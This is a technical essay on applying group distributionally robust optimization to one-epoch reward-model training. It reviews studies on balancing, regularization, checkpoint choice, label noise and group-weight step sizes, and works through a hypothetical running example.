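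The effect of the group weights also depends on how a program averages the losses. *CTC-DRO* (2025), a paper on speech recognition, describes a version of group DRO that draws batches from the whole dataset, averages the losses within each group and then applies the group weights. In the running example, a group weight of 0.25 would give the smallest group an average influence of only 0.12, because the group is missing from more than half of the updates. The weight of a single pair would also depend on how many others from its group were in the batch. *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* (2021) points out that such averaging distorts the weights of individual examples. It instead weights each example's loss separately and averages over the whole batch, which gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient.

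### Balanced training over many epochs

LaBonte and colleagues tested two ways of balancing classes in ERM training, upsampling and upweighting. They fine-tuned a modern image network on CelebA and BERT on CivilComments for 20 epochs each. In CelebA, people who aren't blond outnumber blond people by 5.71 to 1, and in CivilComments, harmless comments outnumber toxic ones by 7.85 to 1. Upsampling drew examples from both classes equally often, while upweighting multiplied the loss of the smaller class by these ratios.

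With both methods, worst-group test accuracy collapsed during training on both datasets, until it was no better than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues believe that the networks overfitted the minority group within the smaller class, such as blond men in CelebA. In support of this, upsampling on CelebA did even worse than in an earlier study that used about a third as much training, and well-tuned early stopping appeared to reduce the drop in accuracy.

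Upweighting failed, which shows that loss weights don't prevent overfitting when the data already repeat. With upweighting, each blond photograph appeared 20 times at 5.71 times the usual weight. With upsampling, it appeared about 3.4 times per epoch, or 67 times over the run, and a toxic comment appeared about 88 times.

It is unclear how many passes it takes for the decline to begin, because LaBonte and colleagues plot it but don't state when it starts. In their CelebA run, the blond photographs took seven or eight epochs to reach 25 passes, the number the smallest group gets in the running example.

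The number of passes can't be the only cause of the collapse. In the same study, upsampling on Waterbirds showed the network each waterbird photograph about 215 times over 100 epochs without a similar collapse. In the one-epoch CelebA experiment, group DRO apparently repeated photographs of blond men 29 times and still did well on them. One difference is that the 20-epoch run also fitted the rest of the data closely, with about 12 passes over the majority class and a final training loss of roughly 0.001. One epoch of group DRO repeats the small groups but gives each large group less than one pass, so the long runs don't show whether a reward model would decline in the same way.

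### Using less of the large groups

Subsetting balances the data by discarding examples from the larger classes or groups, so no example repeats within an epoch. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found that subsetting and reweighting could match the best specialized methods, and that group labels matter more for choosing between models than for training them. LaBonte and colleagues point out that that study's good results with upsampling depended on extensive tuning with group labels.

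In LaBonte and colleagues' experiments, subsetting classes worked best on CelebA, with a worst-group accuracy of 74.1%. It kept all the images of blond men and raised their share of the data from 0.9% to 2.9%. It did harm on Waterbirds, because cutting the landbird class to the size of the waterbird class also reduced the number of landbirds on water from 184 to about 56.

LaBonte and colleagues therefore proposed mixture balancing, which discards only part of the larger class and then samples both classes equally. It gave the best results on Waterbirds (81.1%, with the class ratio cut to 2:1) and CivilComments (77.6%, cut to 3:1). On CelebA it reduced the collapse but didn't beat subsetting.

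Full subsetting by group would discard most of a reward model's training data. In the running example, it would leave 3,200 of the 80,000 pairs, enough for 50 steps. Partial subsetting could keep 8,000 pairs from each chat group and all the coding pairs, 18,400 in total. With equal sampling, an epoch would then take about 288 steps, and the smallest group would get 5.75 effective passes instead of the 25 it would get with the full dataset.

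But the developer could get the same 5.75 passes by keeping all the data and stopping after 288 steps. The draws from the chat groups would then come from a larger pool and repeat fewer pairs. Discarding data only to reduce repetition therefore makes little sense within a single epoch.

Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2023) give a different reason for subsetting in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* When the data have heavy tails, unequal group sizes shift the maximum-margin classifier in a way that harms the worst group, and equal sizes remove the shift. This reason doesn't carry over easily to a reward model trained for one epoch, because the model is probably far from any maximum-margin solution.

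### Shared responses and duplicate prompts

Preference data can repeat text even if no pair comes up twice. When a labeler ranks K responses to a prompt, the ranking yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, and each response appears in K − 1 of them. For example, nine responses give 36 pairs, with each response in eight.

Ouyang and colleagues attribute the overfitting they saw within a single epoch to these K − 1 separate updates per response. When they instead trained on all the pairs from each ranking together, validation accuracy and loss improved considerably. This also takes less computation, because the model scores each response only once.

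Shuffled pairs from one ranking aren't independent. Suppose a labeler ranks response A above B and B above C. Training on the first two comparisons raises the score of A and lowers the score of C, so the model will probably rank A above C even if it has learned nothing general about what makes a response good. The loss on that third pair then underestimates the loss on new data, even though the model hasn't trained on the pair. One labeling mistake can also affect many pairs. If a labeler mistakenly puts the worst of nine responses first, eight of the 36 pairs have the wrong label.

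Batching by ranking is hard to combine with equal group sampling when length defines the groups. A ranking usually contains some pairs in which the labeler preferred the longer response and some in which the labeler preferred the shorter one. These pairs belong to different groups, so sampling by group spreads the ranking over many batches. In a ranking of four responses, each response appears in three pairs. In the worst case, all three are in the smallest group, and with 25 effective passes the response takes part in 75 updates.

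A developer can avoid this by shuffling whole rankings and multiplying each pair's loss by an importance weight for its group. If the groups depended only on prompt type, all the pairs in a ranking would belong to the same group. Equal group sampling could then keep rankings together, but it would still repeat rankings from small groups.

Duplicate prompts also cause repetition. Ouyang and colleagues removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt and allowed at most 200 prompts per user. They also put each user's prompts in only one of the training, validation and test sets. Otherwise, similar prompts from the same user could appear in both training and validation data, and a model that had memorized its training data could appear to generalize.

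Merging several preference datasets can introduce exact copies if the datasets draw on the same source. Suppose 200 of the 800 pairs in the smallest group are copies of others in that group. Equal sampling then gives each of the 600 distinct pairs 33 effective passes on average instead of 25. Plain shuffling would also repeat some pairs within the epoch. Removing duplicates from each dataset before merging doesn't solve this, because a pair can appear once in each of two datasets.

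## Whether the regularization fixes carry over

Sagawa and colleagues restored group DRO's advantage with much stronger ℓ2 penalties, early stopping, and adjustments for group size. They developed these fixes for networks that would otherwise fit every training example. A reward model is unlikely to do that in one epoch, but it can still memorize pairs from a small group that is sampled many times. A fix is therefore useful here mainly if it limits this memorization or adjusts the group weights to account for it.

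### Strong ℓ2 penalties

An ℓ2 penalty adds λ‖θ‖² to the loss, where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared parameters and λ sets the strength. The usual λ for ResNet50 is 0.0001. Sagawa and colleagues raised it to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA, with these effects on worst-group accuracy:

| Dataset | Training, ERM | Training, group DRO | Test, ERM | Test, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 35.7% | 97.5% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
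| CelebA | 40.4% | 93.4% | 37.8% | 86.7% |

Group DRO's worst-group test accuracy had been 76.9% and 41.1% under the standard penalty, so it improved a lot, especially on CelebA. ERM's worst-group accuracy fell on both datasets, although its average test accuracy stayed near 96%. Under the stronger penalty, the networks couldn't fit every example, so ERM's errors fell disproportionately on the small groups, which group DRO prevented.

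Even with the penalty, the Waterbirds network trained with group DRO probably classified all 56 training photographs in its smallest group, waterbirds on land, correctly. That group's accuracy was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. A training accuracy of 100% and a test accuracy of 84.6% would give the 15.4-point gap.

Sagawa and colleagues tried seven values of λ from 0.01 to 10 with BERT on MultiNLI, and worst-group accuracy was similar to or worse than with no penalty. This result is more relevant to reward models than the gains on images, since reward models are also pretrained transformers.

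### Weight decay in one epoch

Developers usually train language models with AdamW, a version of the Adam optimizer with decoupled weight decay. Adam rescales each parameter's gradient, which would distort an ℓ2 penalty included in the loss. AdamW instead shrinks the parameters in a separate step:

θ ← (1 − ηλ) × θ − η × (Adam's update)

Here η is the learning rate and λ is the decay coefficient. The running example uses a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, so each step shrinks the parameters by one part in a million. Over 1,250 steps this adds up to about 0.125%, or about half that if the learning rate falls steadily to zero. Shrinking the output layer by 0.125% would lower a margin of 2 to 1.9975.

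The image experiments involved far more shrinkage. The next table estimates how much each setting would shrink the parameters if nothing else changed them. The estimates assume that the runs with strong penalties were as long as the standard ones, that the penalty adds λθ to the gradient, and that the momentum of 0.9 multiplies the long-run effect of each gradient by 10.

| Training run | Steps | Learning rate | λ | Shrinkage |
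|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 11,400 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 1.1% |
| Waterbirds, strong | 11,400 | 0.00001 | 1.0 | 68% |
| CelebA, standard | 63,600 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.6% |
| CelebA, strong | 63,600 | 0.00001 | 0.1 | 47% |
| Running example | 1,250 | 0.00001 | 0.1 | 0.125% |

Ordinary weight decay in a one-epoch reward model is thus even weaker than the standard penalties that failed to prevent the collapse. The comparison is rough, because batch normalization in a ResNet50 cancels much of the direct effect of smaller parameters. For this reason, Sagawa and colleagues had to lower the learning rate when they strengthened the penalty, and the slower training may have contributed to their results.

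A much larger decay coefficient would have a noticeable effect, but it would also damage the pretrained model by shrinking the parameters it learned in pretraining. Shrinking them by 10% in 1,250 steps takes a coefficient of about 8.4. This damage may be why no value of λ helped BERT. If the software applied the penalty as AdamW's weight decay and training lasted three epochs, the smallest value shrank the parameters by 0.2% and the largest by 86%, so the range probably included penalties strong enough to have a noticeable effect.

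A penalty on the distance from the pretrained parameters θ₀ avoids this damage. It replaces ‖θ‖² with ‖θ − θ₀‖², so it pulls the model towards its starting point instead of towards zero. At the usual coefficient of 0.1, it would also do almost nothing in one epoch, undoing at most 0.125% of any change. But a developer can use a much larger coefficient. At 100, a parameter that the data push steadily in one direction would move 57% as far as it would without the penalty. Decay towards zero with the same coefficient would shrink every pretrained parameter by 71%.

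The distance penalty limits useful learning as well as memorization, since both require changing the parameters. Sagawa and colleagues didn't test the penalty, so its effect on small groups is uncertain.

### Early stopping and the choice of checkpoint

Training for one epoch is already a form of early stopping, and early stopping was enough for group DRO to do far better than ERM in the original image experiments. A developer still has to choose which checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from some point in training) to use. For their main comparison, Sagawa and colleagues used the epoch with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. A reward model trained for one epoch has no earlier epochs to choose from, so the developer has to save checkpoints within the epoch.

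The choice is only as reliable as the validation data for the smallest group. If the developer sets aside a random 5% of the pairs in the running example, the smallest group has 40 validation pairs. At an accuracy of 55%, the standard error is 7.9 percentage points, larger than most plausible differences between checkpoints. Setting aside 200 of the group's pairs would still leave a standard error of 3.5 points and would remove a quarter of the group's data from training.

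Sagawa and colleagues built their datasets in a way that avoided much of this problem. Their Waterbirds validation set has as many waterbirds on land as on water, and they used larger MultiNLI validation and test sets than usual to measure its rare groups. They warn that choosing settings by worst-group accuracy would be harder and noisier if the validation set were as skewed as the training data.

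The highest of several noisy accuracies also tends to overstate the true accuracy of the checkpoint it belongs to. If ten checkpoints were equally good and their measurement errors were independent, the best would appear about 1.5 standard errors better than it was, or about 12 percentage points with 40 validation pairs. The real bias would be smaller, because the checkpoints are all measured on the same pairs, which makes their errors correlated. The developer still needs separate test pairs to measure the accuracy of the chosen model.

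A falling learning rate makes it harder to interpret a comparison between the halfway checkpoint and the final model. Suppose the rate falls linearly from 0.00001 to zero over 1,250 steps. At step 625, the model has received 75% of the run's total learning rate, and the current rate is still half its initial value. A run planned to end at step 625 would apply only 50% of that total, and its rate would have reached zero. The halfway checkpoint is therefore a poor guide to what a shorter run would produce. It may do worse than the final model simply because its last updates were larger and noisier, even if training for the full epoch harmed the small group.

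Late checkpoints, by contrast, are almost the same model, because the last 125 steps account for only 1% of the learning rate summed over all steps. Differences in worst-group accuracy between these checkpoints are therefore mostly noise.

A cleaner test is to train separate models for 312, 625 and 1,250 steps, each with a learning rate that falls to zero by the end. Together these runs take 1.75 times as much compute as a single epoch. Sagawa and colleagues used a fixed learning rate for their image networks, which avoids the problem, but they used one that falls linearly for BERT.

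### Adjustments for group size

Small groups usually have larger generalization gaps, so a low training loss is less reassuring for them. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added an estimate of the gap to each group's training loss:

minimize over θ: max over g of [L̂_g(θ) + C/√n_g]

Here L̂_g is the average training loss in group g, n_g is the number of training examples in that group, and C is a constant the developer chooses. The square root comes from theoretical bounds on generalization, which typically shrink in proportion to 1/√n as the number of examples n grows.

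The added term, C/√n_g, doesn't depend on the parameters, so it doesn't change any example's gradient and acts only through the group weights. In the online algorithm, the multiplier for a group's weight becomes exp(η_q × (loss + C/√n_g)), which gives small groups more weight than their training losses alone would. Under ERM the adjustment would have no effect, because it would add the same constant to every model's average loss.

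Combined with the strong ℓ2 penalties, the adjustment raised group DRO's worst-group test accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. The CelebA gain is two more correct classifications among the 180 test photographs of blond men. The Waterbirds gain is much larger than the standard error, but average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. The best value of C on Waterbirds was 2, which adds 0.27 to the loss of the smallest group and 0.03 to that of the largest. At C = 4, results improved for the small groups but worsened for the large ones.

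With C = 1, the term is 0.035 for a group of 800 preference pairs and 0.005 for a group of 40,000. Group DRO would then treat the two groups as equally bad when the small group's training loss was 0.03 lower than the large group's. This correction is minor, since the group losses in the running example range from 0.45 to 0.90.

Even this correction may not make sense, depending on how training uses the data. If every draw is a new, independent pair, there is no gap to correct, and the adjustment would favor small groups whether or not the model did badly on them. A developer who shuffles the data, uses each pair once and weights the losses should therefore set C to zero, unless there is another reason to favor small groups.

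When training draws equally from each group, each pair in the smallest group appears about 25 times, and the rationale applies again. In the earlier example, repetition left the smallest coding group's training loss 0.50 below its loss on new pairs. That was also 0.22 below the loss on the 31,200 chat pairs with shorter preferred responses, so the algorithm treated chat as the worse group. C would have to exceed 7.4 to restore the correct order and reach about 14 to make up the whole gap of 0.50. Sagawa and colleagues searched only values from 0 to 5, which may be too small for noisy preference data, although the gap in this example is invented.

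They also report that the adjustment helped when they stopped training early, but give no figures and leave closer study to later work. That finding would fit the repetition account, because those runs almost certainly sampled groups equally.

The formula isn't well suited to a single epoch because it depends on the size of the group but not on how often training has repeated the group's pairs. It therefore applies the same correction at the first step, when there is no gap, as at the last. A developer could instead measure the gap by keeping some of the group's pairs out of training, and use the model's loss on them to set the group weights. If individual losses have a standard deviation of 0.6, as assumed earlier, 100 such pairs would give the group's loss with a standard error of 0.06, which is precise enough to detect a gap of 0.50. Pairs used to set the weights could not also give an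 unbiased measure of the finished model.

### Low-rank adaptation

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) replaces some of the model's pretrained weight matrices. Each such matrix W₀ becomes

W₀ + s × BA

where s is a fixed scaling factor and training changes only the narrow matrices B and A. Their shared inner dimension r, the rank, limits how complex the change can be. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank of 32 means training 262,144 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

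With LoRA, weight decay also moves the model back towards its pretrained parameters, as a distance penalty would, because shrinking the matrices A and B towards zero shrinks the learned change. At the usual settings, the decay over one epoch is still very small.

Even with this restriction, the model is large enough to memorize its data. Applying LoRA with a rank of 32 to two such matrices in each of 32 layers gives 16.8 million trainable parameters, or about 210 for each of the 80,000 pairs. The reward models that Verhoeven and colleagues trained with LoRA memorized pairs after seeing them once.

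LoRA may still slow overfitting. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained reward models with LoRA for two epochs. The validation loss had nearly converged by then, and a third epoch brought no improvement. They trained all the parameters of a larger model for only one epoch, because they consider full training more prone to overfitting. The two recipes also differed in dataset, batch size and learning rate, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

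Evidence on how low-rank fine-tuning affects small groups is mixed. *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models* (Ding, Liu et al., 2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on image models and 7-billion-parameter language models, across groups defined by attributes such as gender, race and religion. LoRA made disparities worse in some cases, but there was no consistent pattern, and in many cases it was at least as fair as full fine-tuning. *Low-rank finetuning for LLMs* (2024) reports that in classification, lower ranks widened the gap between majority and minority groups and reduced accuracy on underrepresented groups. It also reports that models fine-tuned at low rank to reduce toxicity tended to keep more of the original model's toxicity.

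Both results can hold if a low rank has two effects. It makes exceptions harder to memorize, but it can also keep the model from learning a rule that works for the small group. Which effect matters more would depend on how well the pretrained model already handles that group. Neither paper studies group DRO, which might offset the second effect by directing the model's limited capacity to the groups with the highest losses.

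### Retraining only the last layer

In last-layer retraining, a developer trains the whole network with ERM, then discards the final layer and trains a new one on held-out data. The idea is that ERM may learn the useful features but rely too heavily on the shortcut when it combines them. For a reward model, the second stage is logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' final hidden states.

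Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated why retraining the last layer sometimes helps even when the held-out data are imbalanced. They varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of that of the majority groups, separately in the original training data and the held-out data, while keeping the total amount of data the same. Retraining clearly improved on ERM only when the held-out data were better balanced than the original training data, and it brought no gain when the two were equally imbalanced. The benefit therefore comes from the balance of the held-out data, so retraining the last layer on a random sample of preference pairs is unlikely to help a small group.

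Hill and colleagues had first suspected that the maximum-margin solution was responsible. But on three datasets, the retrained layer was still some way from that solution after ten times the usual number of steps. The smallest margin in a group also poorly predicted that group's test accuracy, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53. Zhang (2025), in *Group Robustness Under the Microscope*, a thesis on the same line of work, found that average margins were more closely related to group accuracy than minimum margins were. The slow convergence suggests that loss weights would also keep some influence during retraining, even though theory predicts that they eventually lose it in linear models like the last layer.

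Retraining the last layer can also repair some of the damage from minority overfitting. When Hill and colleagues trained whole networks with group-balanced upsampling or upweighting, worst-group accuracy fell sharply during training on CelebA and CivilComments. Upweighting also caused a decline on MultiNLI. In a separate experiment on CelebA, ERM with upweighted classes had very poor worst-group accuracy, but class-balanced retraining of the last layer raised it to about the level of the best class-balanced ERM network. The hidden states apparently still contained information that the original last layer had used poorly.

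In the running example, the developer could set aside 200 pairs from each group, train the reward model for one epoch on the rest, and fit a new output layer to the 800 balanced pairs. Fitting the layer takes little computation, because the transformer has to process each response only once. But if the hidden state has 4,096 numbers, the layer has more features than pairs and could probably fit all 800, including those with wrong labels. The second stage could therefore reach interpolation even if the first stage ended far from it.

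A strong ℓ2 penalty suits this stage better than the first. The problem is convex and small enough to train to convergence, so the penalty has its full effect, and it shrinks only the new layer, not the pretrained parameters. The developer could also minimize the worst group's loss instead of the average, and the convergence guarantee for group DRO would then apply. But the smallest group would still have few pairs, so the strength of the penalty would be hard to choose.

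Two results on MultiNLI suggest that the method will help less on preference data than on images. In the comparison of class-balancing methods, ERM had better worst-group accuracy than every version of last-layer retraining. When group sizes were varied, worst-group accuracy also fell as the groups approached equal size, so equal group sizes aren't always best.

The other reason is that the hidden states must contain the relevant information. Yang and colleagues trained a new output network on top of a frozen pretrained language model. With 400,000 preference pairs, it ranked 63.8% of test pairs correctly, compared with 72.1% when they also fine-tuned the language model. This shows that much of the learning has to happen in the first stage, although the experiment didn't test last-layer retraining, which keeps the fine-tuned hidden states.

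### Regularizing hidden states

A reward model's output layer usually starts with random parameters. In the first updates, these can push the hidden states away from what the model learned in pretraining. Yang and colleagues try to prevent this by keeping the layer that predicts text and training it alongside the reward layer, on the same hidden states:

total loss = (1 − α) × Bradley–Terry loss + α × text loss

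In the recommended version, the text loss falls as the model gives a higher probability to the preferred response, and α is 0.01 by default. The method therefore preserves the model's ability to generate text, which weight decay towards zero would gradually damage. It also takes effect from the first step, so it doesn't need a long run to matter.

The improvement was largest on data unlike the training data. With 40,000 training pairs, regularization raised accuracy from 68.8% to 71.5% on new pairs from the same source, and from 70.3% to 78.7% on a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. With 8,000 pairs, fine-tuning without the text loss scored 65.1% on that separate test, compared with 68.8% when the language model was left unchanged and 71.9% for the regularized model.

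Yang and colleagues don't report accuracy by training group. The nearest substitute is accuracy on each of RewardBench's four categories of test pairs. The ordinary reward models did worst on Chat-Hard, the category of difficult chat comparisons, and the method improved accuracy on it in every case.

| Pretrained model | Training pairs | Ordinary training | With text loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 40,000 | 37.3% | 41.9% |
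| Gemma 2B | 400,000 | 38.0% | 42.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 40,000 | 50.7% | 54.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 400,000 | 52.4% | 55.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | About 700,000 | 65.1% | 67.8% |

The Llama model is the only one in the table trained for a single epoch, with all its parameters free to change. Other researchers had trained the ordinary model in that row from the same starting point and on the same data. The gains are consistent but modest, and the smaller Gemma model still ranked most of these pairs incorrectly. The categories are types of test question, not groups the developer defined for training, so the table doesn't show whether the method would help with shorter preferred responses.

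Label smoothing was less reliable. It gave every pair a soft label of 0.9, which keeps the loss at 0.33 or higher, but Chat-Hard accuracy fell in three of the four comparisons on the Gemma and Mistral models. Keeping the loss above zero evidently isn't enough to improve accuracy on the hardest category.

Park and colleagues regularize hidden states using the average hidden state of each group. Differences between the averages of groups with the same label but different backgrounds indicate the shortcut, and differences between the averages of groups with the same background but different labels indicate the useful feature. The method adds a penalty to the worst-group loss when the final layer relies on the shortcut and lowers the loss when it relies on the useful feature.

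It reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.2% on Waterbirds and 91.4% on CelebA, 12.6 and 2.4 points above the benchmark figures for group DRO. But well-tuned group DRO had already done as well on Waterbirds, so much of the gain there may reflect tuning.

The idea would need some changes to work for a reward model, because the preferred response in a pair has no fixed class like "waterbird". A developer could take the difference between the two hidden states in each pair, then compare the average difference for longer-preferred pairs with the average for shorter-preferred pairs. With equal sampling, a batch in the running example contains only about 16 pairs from each group, so these averages would be noisy unless the developer combined them over many batches.

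## Ways group DRO can still fail in one epoch

A reward model can finish training far from zero training loss, with little memorization in any group, and still gain nothing from group DRO. Some groups have noisier labels than others, so their losses stay high however good the model is, and group DRO keeps upweighting them. The group weights may also change too slowly to matter within 1,250 steps, or fluctuate with sampling noise when a small group is rare in each batch. The model may learn a shortcut before the weights adjust.

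### Unequal label noise

Group DRO gives more weight to a group with a high loss whether or not the model can reduce that loss. Suppose the labels match the better answer 95% of the time in one group, such as coding questions with checkable answers, and 65% of the time in another, such as requests for poems. The same calculation as for the overall loss floor gives lowest possible expected losses of about 0.20 and 0.65. Even a perfect reward model would have a higher loss on the poems, so group DRO would still give them more weight.

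The group DRO objective therefore can't fall below 0.65. Once the loss on the disputed pairs reaches that floor, the objective is the same for any loss up to 0.65 on the clean pairs. A margin of 0.1 is enough to bring the clean pairs' loss down to 0.65, although their best margin is 2.94.

If one model could reach both floors and training lasted long enough, the uneven weights would do little harm, because the disputed group's average gradient is zero at its floor. In a short run, they slow down learning on the clean pairs. They also matter when improving one group makes the other worse, as in this invented choice between two models:

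| Model | Loss, clean labels | Loss, disputed labels | Highest loss | Highest loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.30 |

Group DRO prefers model B, which gives up 0.25 on the clean pairs to gain 0.02 on the disputed ones.

This failure differs from interpolation collapse because the group losses can be accurate. A single pass over new pairs would measure 0.20 and 0.65 correctly, but group DRO treats the two losses as comparable when they aren't.

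Speech recognition may be an example. In one *CTC-DRO* experiment, group DRO raised the character error rate on the worst language, Cantonese, from 66.9% to 105.4%, and the average across languages from 19.5% to 38.8%. (The rate can exceed 100% because extra characters count as errors.) The step size for the group weights was only 0.001. The paper's proposed remedy includes matching group losses for length, which suggests that the original losses weren't comparable between languages, though label noise need not have been the cause.

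*Ranking & Reweighting Improves Group Distributional Robustness* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also notes that group DRO does poorly when groups differ in how much predictive signal they contain. The paper's method weights groups by their accuracy rank instead of their loss. This limits how large the weights can become, but it wouldn't identify label noise, because a group with noisy labels also has low measured accuracy.

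### Subtracting the achievable loss

A more direct remedy is to subtract from each group's loss the lowest loss that any available model could achieve there:

minimize over θ: max over g of [L_g(θ) − L_g*]

Here L_g* is the lowest expected loss on group g, and the difference is the excess loss, or regret. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) proposes this objective and shows in a small example why it can be better. In one group every value is 0.1, and in the other each value is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The learner must choose 0.3 or 0.6 as its estimate of the mean for both groups, and the loss is squared error.

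| Estimate | Loss, constant group | Loss, noisy group | Highest loss | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

The true means are 0.1 and 0.5, so 0.3 is a reasonable compromise. But 0.25 of the noisy group's loss is unavoidable, which is enough to give 0.6 the lower worst-case loss. Regret compares each loss with the lower of the two estimates' losses for that group, so minimizing regret selects 0.3.

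Agarwal and Zhang also give a case where minimizing regret leads to the worse choice. In a version with round numbers, one model has a loss of 0 in the first group and 1 in the second, another has 0.50 and 0.90, and a third has 0.51 and 0.40. Their highest regrets are 0.60, 0.50 and 0.51, so minimizing the highest regret selects the second model. Compared with the third, its loss is 0.01 lower in the first group but 0.50 higher in the second. This happens because regret in the first group is measured against the first model's loss of 0, which no acceptable model can match. Agarwal and Zhang warn that overfitting can produce such baselines in practice.

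That warning matters for reward models because a developer has to estimate L_g*. Agarwal and Zhang estimate it as the lowest average loss on each group's training examples. A model with billions of parameters can bring this loss close to zero on 800 hard-labeled pairs, even if some of the labels are wrong. Subtracting a number that small barely changes the group's loss, so with a large enough model the remedy is nearly the same as ordinary group DRO.

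In *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023) avoid this by using new examples throughout. For each of the m groups, they train a separate model on T examples and measure its loss on another T. They then train the shared model on T more examples per group, subtracting each group's measured loss from the shared model's loss on that group. This takes 3mT examples, although they note that the middle stage isn't essential. They also propose a version that trains the m group models alongside the shared one, which would mean four extra reward models in the running example.

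Dividing the smallest group's 800 pairs among the three stages leaves about 266 for each. A reward model trained on 266 pairs will probably have a loss well above the lowest achievable. Subtracting that loss would underestimate the smallest group's excess loss, so group DRO would give that group too little weight. The theory also requires a convex loss.

Xie and colleagues subtract the loss of a model trained with ERM, so they need only one reference model for all groups. For a reward model, this takes one extra training run, and the developer can then compute and store the reference loss of every pair. But the ERM model's loss in a group can be higher than the lowest loss any model could achieve there. If ERM relies on length, its loss will be high on pairs whose preferred response is shorter, and subtracting that loss will hide the problem. Suppose ERM ends with a loss of 0.90 in the smallest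 group of the running example, where the floor is 0.44. A model with the same loss would have an excess loss of zero in that group, although its loss could still fall by 0.46.

Xie and colleagues set negative excess losses to zero for each token, because the optimizer they adapted requires a non-negative loss. Applying the same rule to each pair in reward model training would give extra weight to groups where the reward model and the reference model disagree more, even if neither was better overall. For example, if the reward model's loss was 0.3 lower than the reference's on half of a group's pairs and 0.3 higher on the other half, its average excess loss would be zero, but the rule would make it 0.15.

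A developer could estimate the floor more cheaply by getting a second label for 200 pairs in each group and working back from how often the two labels agree. If labels match the majority view 95% of the time, as in the clean group, two independent labelers agree on 90.5% of pairs. At 65%, as in the disputed group, they agree on 54.5%. An agreement rate off by one standard error would move either floor by about 0.04. If some pairs are much harder than others, the true floors could be up to 0.07 lower for the clean group and 0.02 lower for the disputed group. These errors are small compared with the 0.45 gap between the two floors. Like the adjustment for group size, subtracting the floor changes only the group weights, not the gradient of any pair.

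Developers can also limit the weights without estimating a floor. *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ For Speech Representation Learning* (2026) adds a penalty to group DRO for moving the group weights away from equality:

minimize over θ: max over q of [Σ_g q_g L_g(θ) − λ × KL(q ‖ u)]

Here u gives every group the same weight, KL(q ‖ u) measures how far q is from u, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For fixed losses, the weights that maximize this expression are proportional to exp(L_g/λ). With λ = 0.5, a group whose floor is 0.45 higher than another's gets 2.5 times the weight when both are at their floors, however long training lasts. The penalty limits a group's weight just as much when its high loss reflects a real weakness. With the losses in the running example, the smallest group would get 41% of the weight and the largest chat group 17%.

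### How fast the group weights adapt

Sagawa and colleagues' published algorithm updates one group's weight for each example it draws. *algorithms/groupDRO.py*, a public implementation, instead updates every group's weight once per step, using the average loss of that group's examples in the batch. In the running example, each group's weight then changes 1,250 times in an epoch instead of about 20,000, so at the same step size η_q, the weights move only a sixteenth as far.

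If two groups differ in loss by a constant amount d, the ratio of their weights after T steps is

exp(η_q × d × T)

The table uses η_q = 0.01. Its last column gives the ratio's average over the run, weighted by the model's learning rate, which falls linearly to zero.

| Difference in loss | Ratio after 1,250 steps | Average ratio, weighted by learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 0.20 | 12 | 2.8 |
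| 0.45 | 280 | 17 |

With a loss difference of 0.05, group DRO behaves almost the same as fixed equal weights. A difference of 0.20 eventually produces a large weight ratio, but most of the increase comes when the learning rate is low and the model can no longer change much. With a difference of 0.45, the gap between the two loss floors in the label-noise example, the weights become very uneven even though the model has nothing left to learn in the disputed group. The same step size can therefore be too small to correct a modest, fixable weakness and too large when the groups differ in label noise.

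The group losses still differ and still contain useful information, so this is not interpolation collapse. The weights haven't had time to reflect the difference. A larger η_q solves that problem, but not the delay from adding up past losses. Suppose group A's loss is 0.20 higher than group B's for the first 625 steps and 0.20 lower for the remaining 625. Halfway through, A has 3.5 times B's weight. The ratio then falls but reaches 1 only at the last step, so A has the higher weight throughout the second half even though its loss is lower. With the same losses, a larger η_q would make this imbalance worse, though in practice larger weights would also change the losses sooner.

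Weights proportional to exp(L_g/λ) respond immediately to the current losses if the developer recalculates them at every step, but they are noisier because they don't average over earlier batches. Xie and colleagues keep the cumulative update but mix in 0.1% equal weighting at each step. With four groups, this keeps every weight at or above 0.00025, which limits how far a neglected group's weight has to rise to recover.

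Methods that change the group weights only between epochs can't work when training lasts one epoch. Liu and colleagues rank the groups by training accuracy after each epoch and use the ranking to set the weights for the next one. The first epoch in their method is always ordinary ERM, so a reward model trained for one epoch would never use the group weights.

### What the convergence bound guarantees

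The convergence bound of Sagawa and colleagues gives one way to ask whether an epoch is long enough. An earlier calculation counted all 80,000 pairs as separate draws, but training in batches of 64 makes only 1,250 updates. With m = 4, T = 1,250 and all the constants (the upper limits on the parameters, the gradient and the loss) equal to 1, the bound is

8 × √(10 × (1 + 1.386) / 1,250) ≈ 1.1

With these constants, every loss lies between 0 and 1, so no model's loss can exceed the best model's by more than 1, and the bound therefore guarantees nothing. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would take about 153,000 steps, or 122 epochs.

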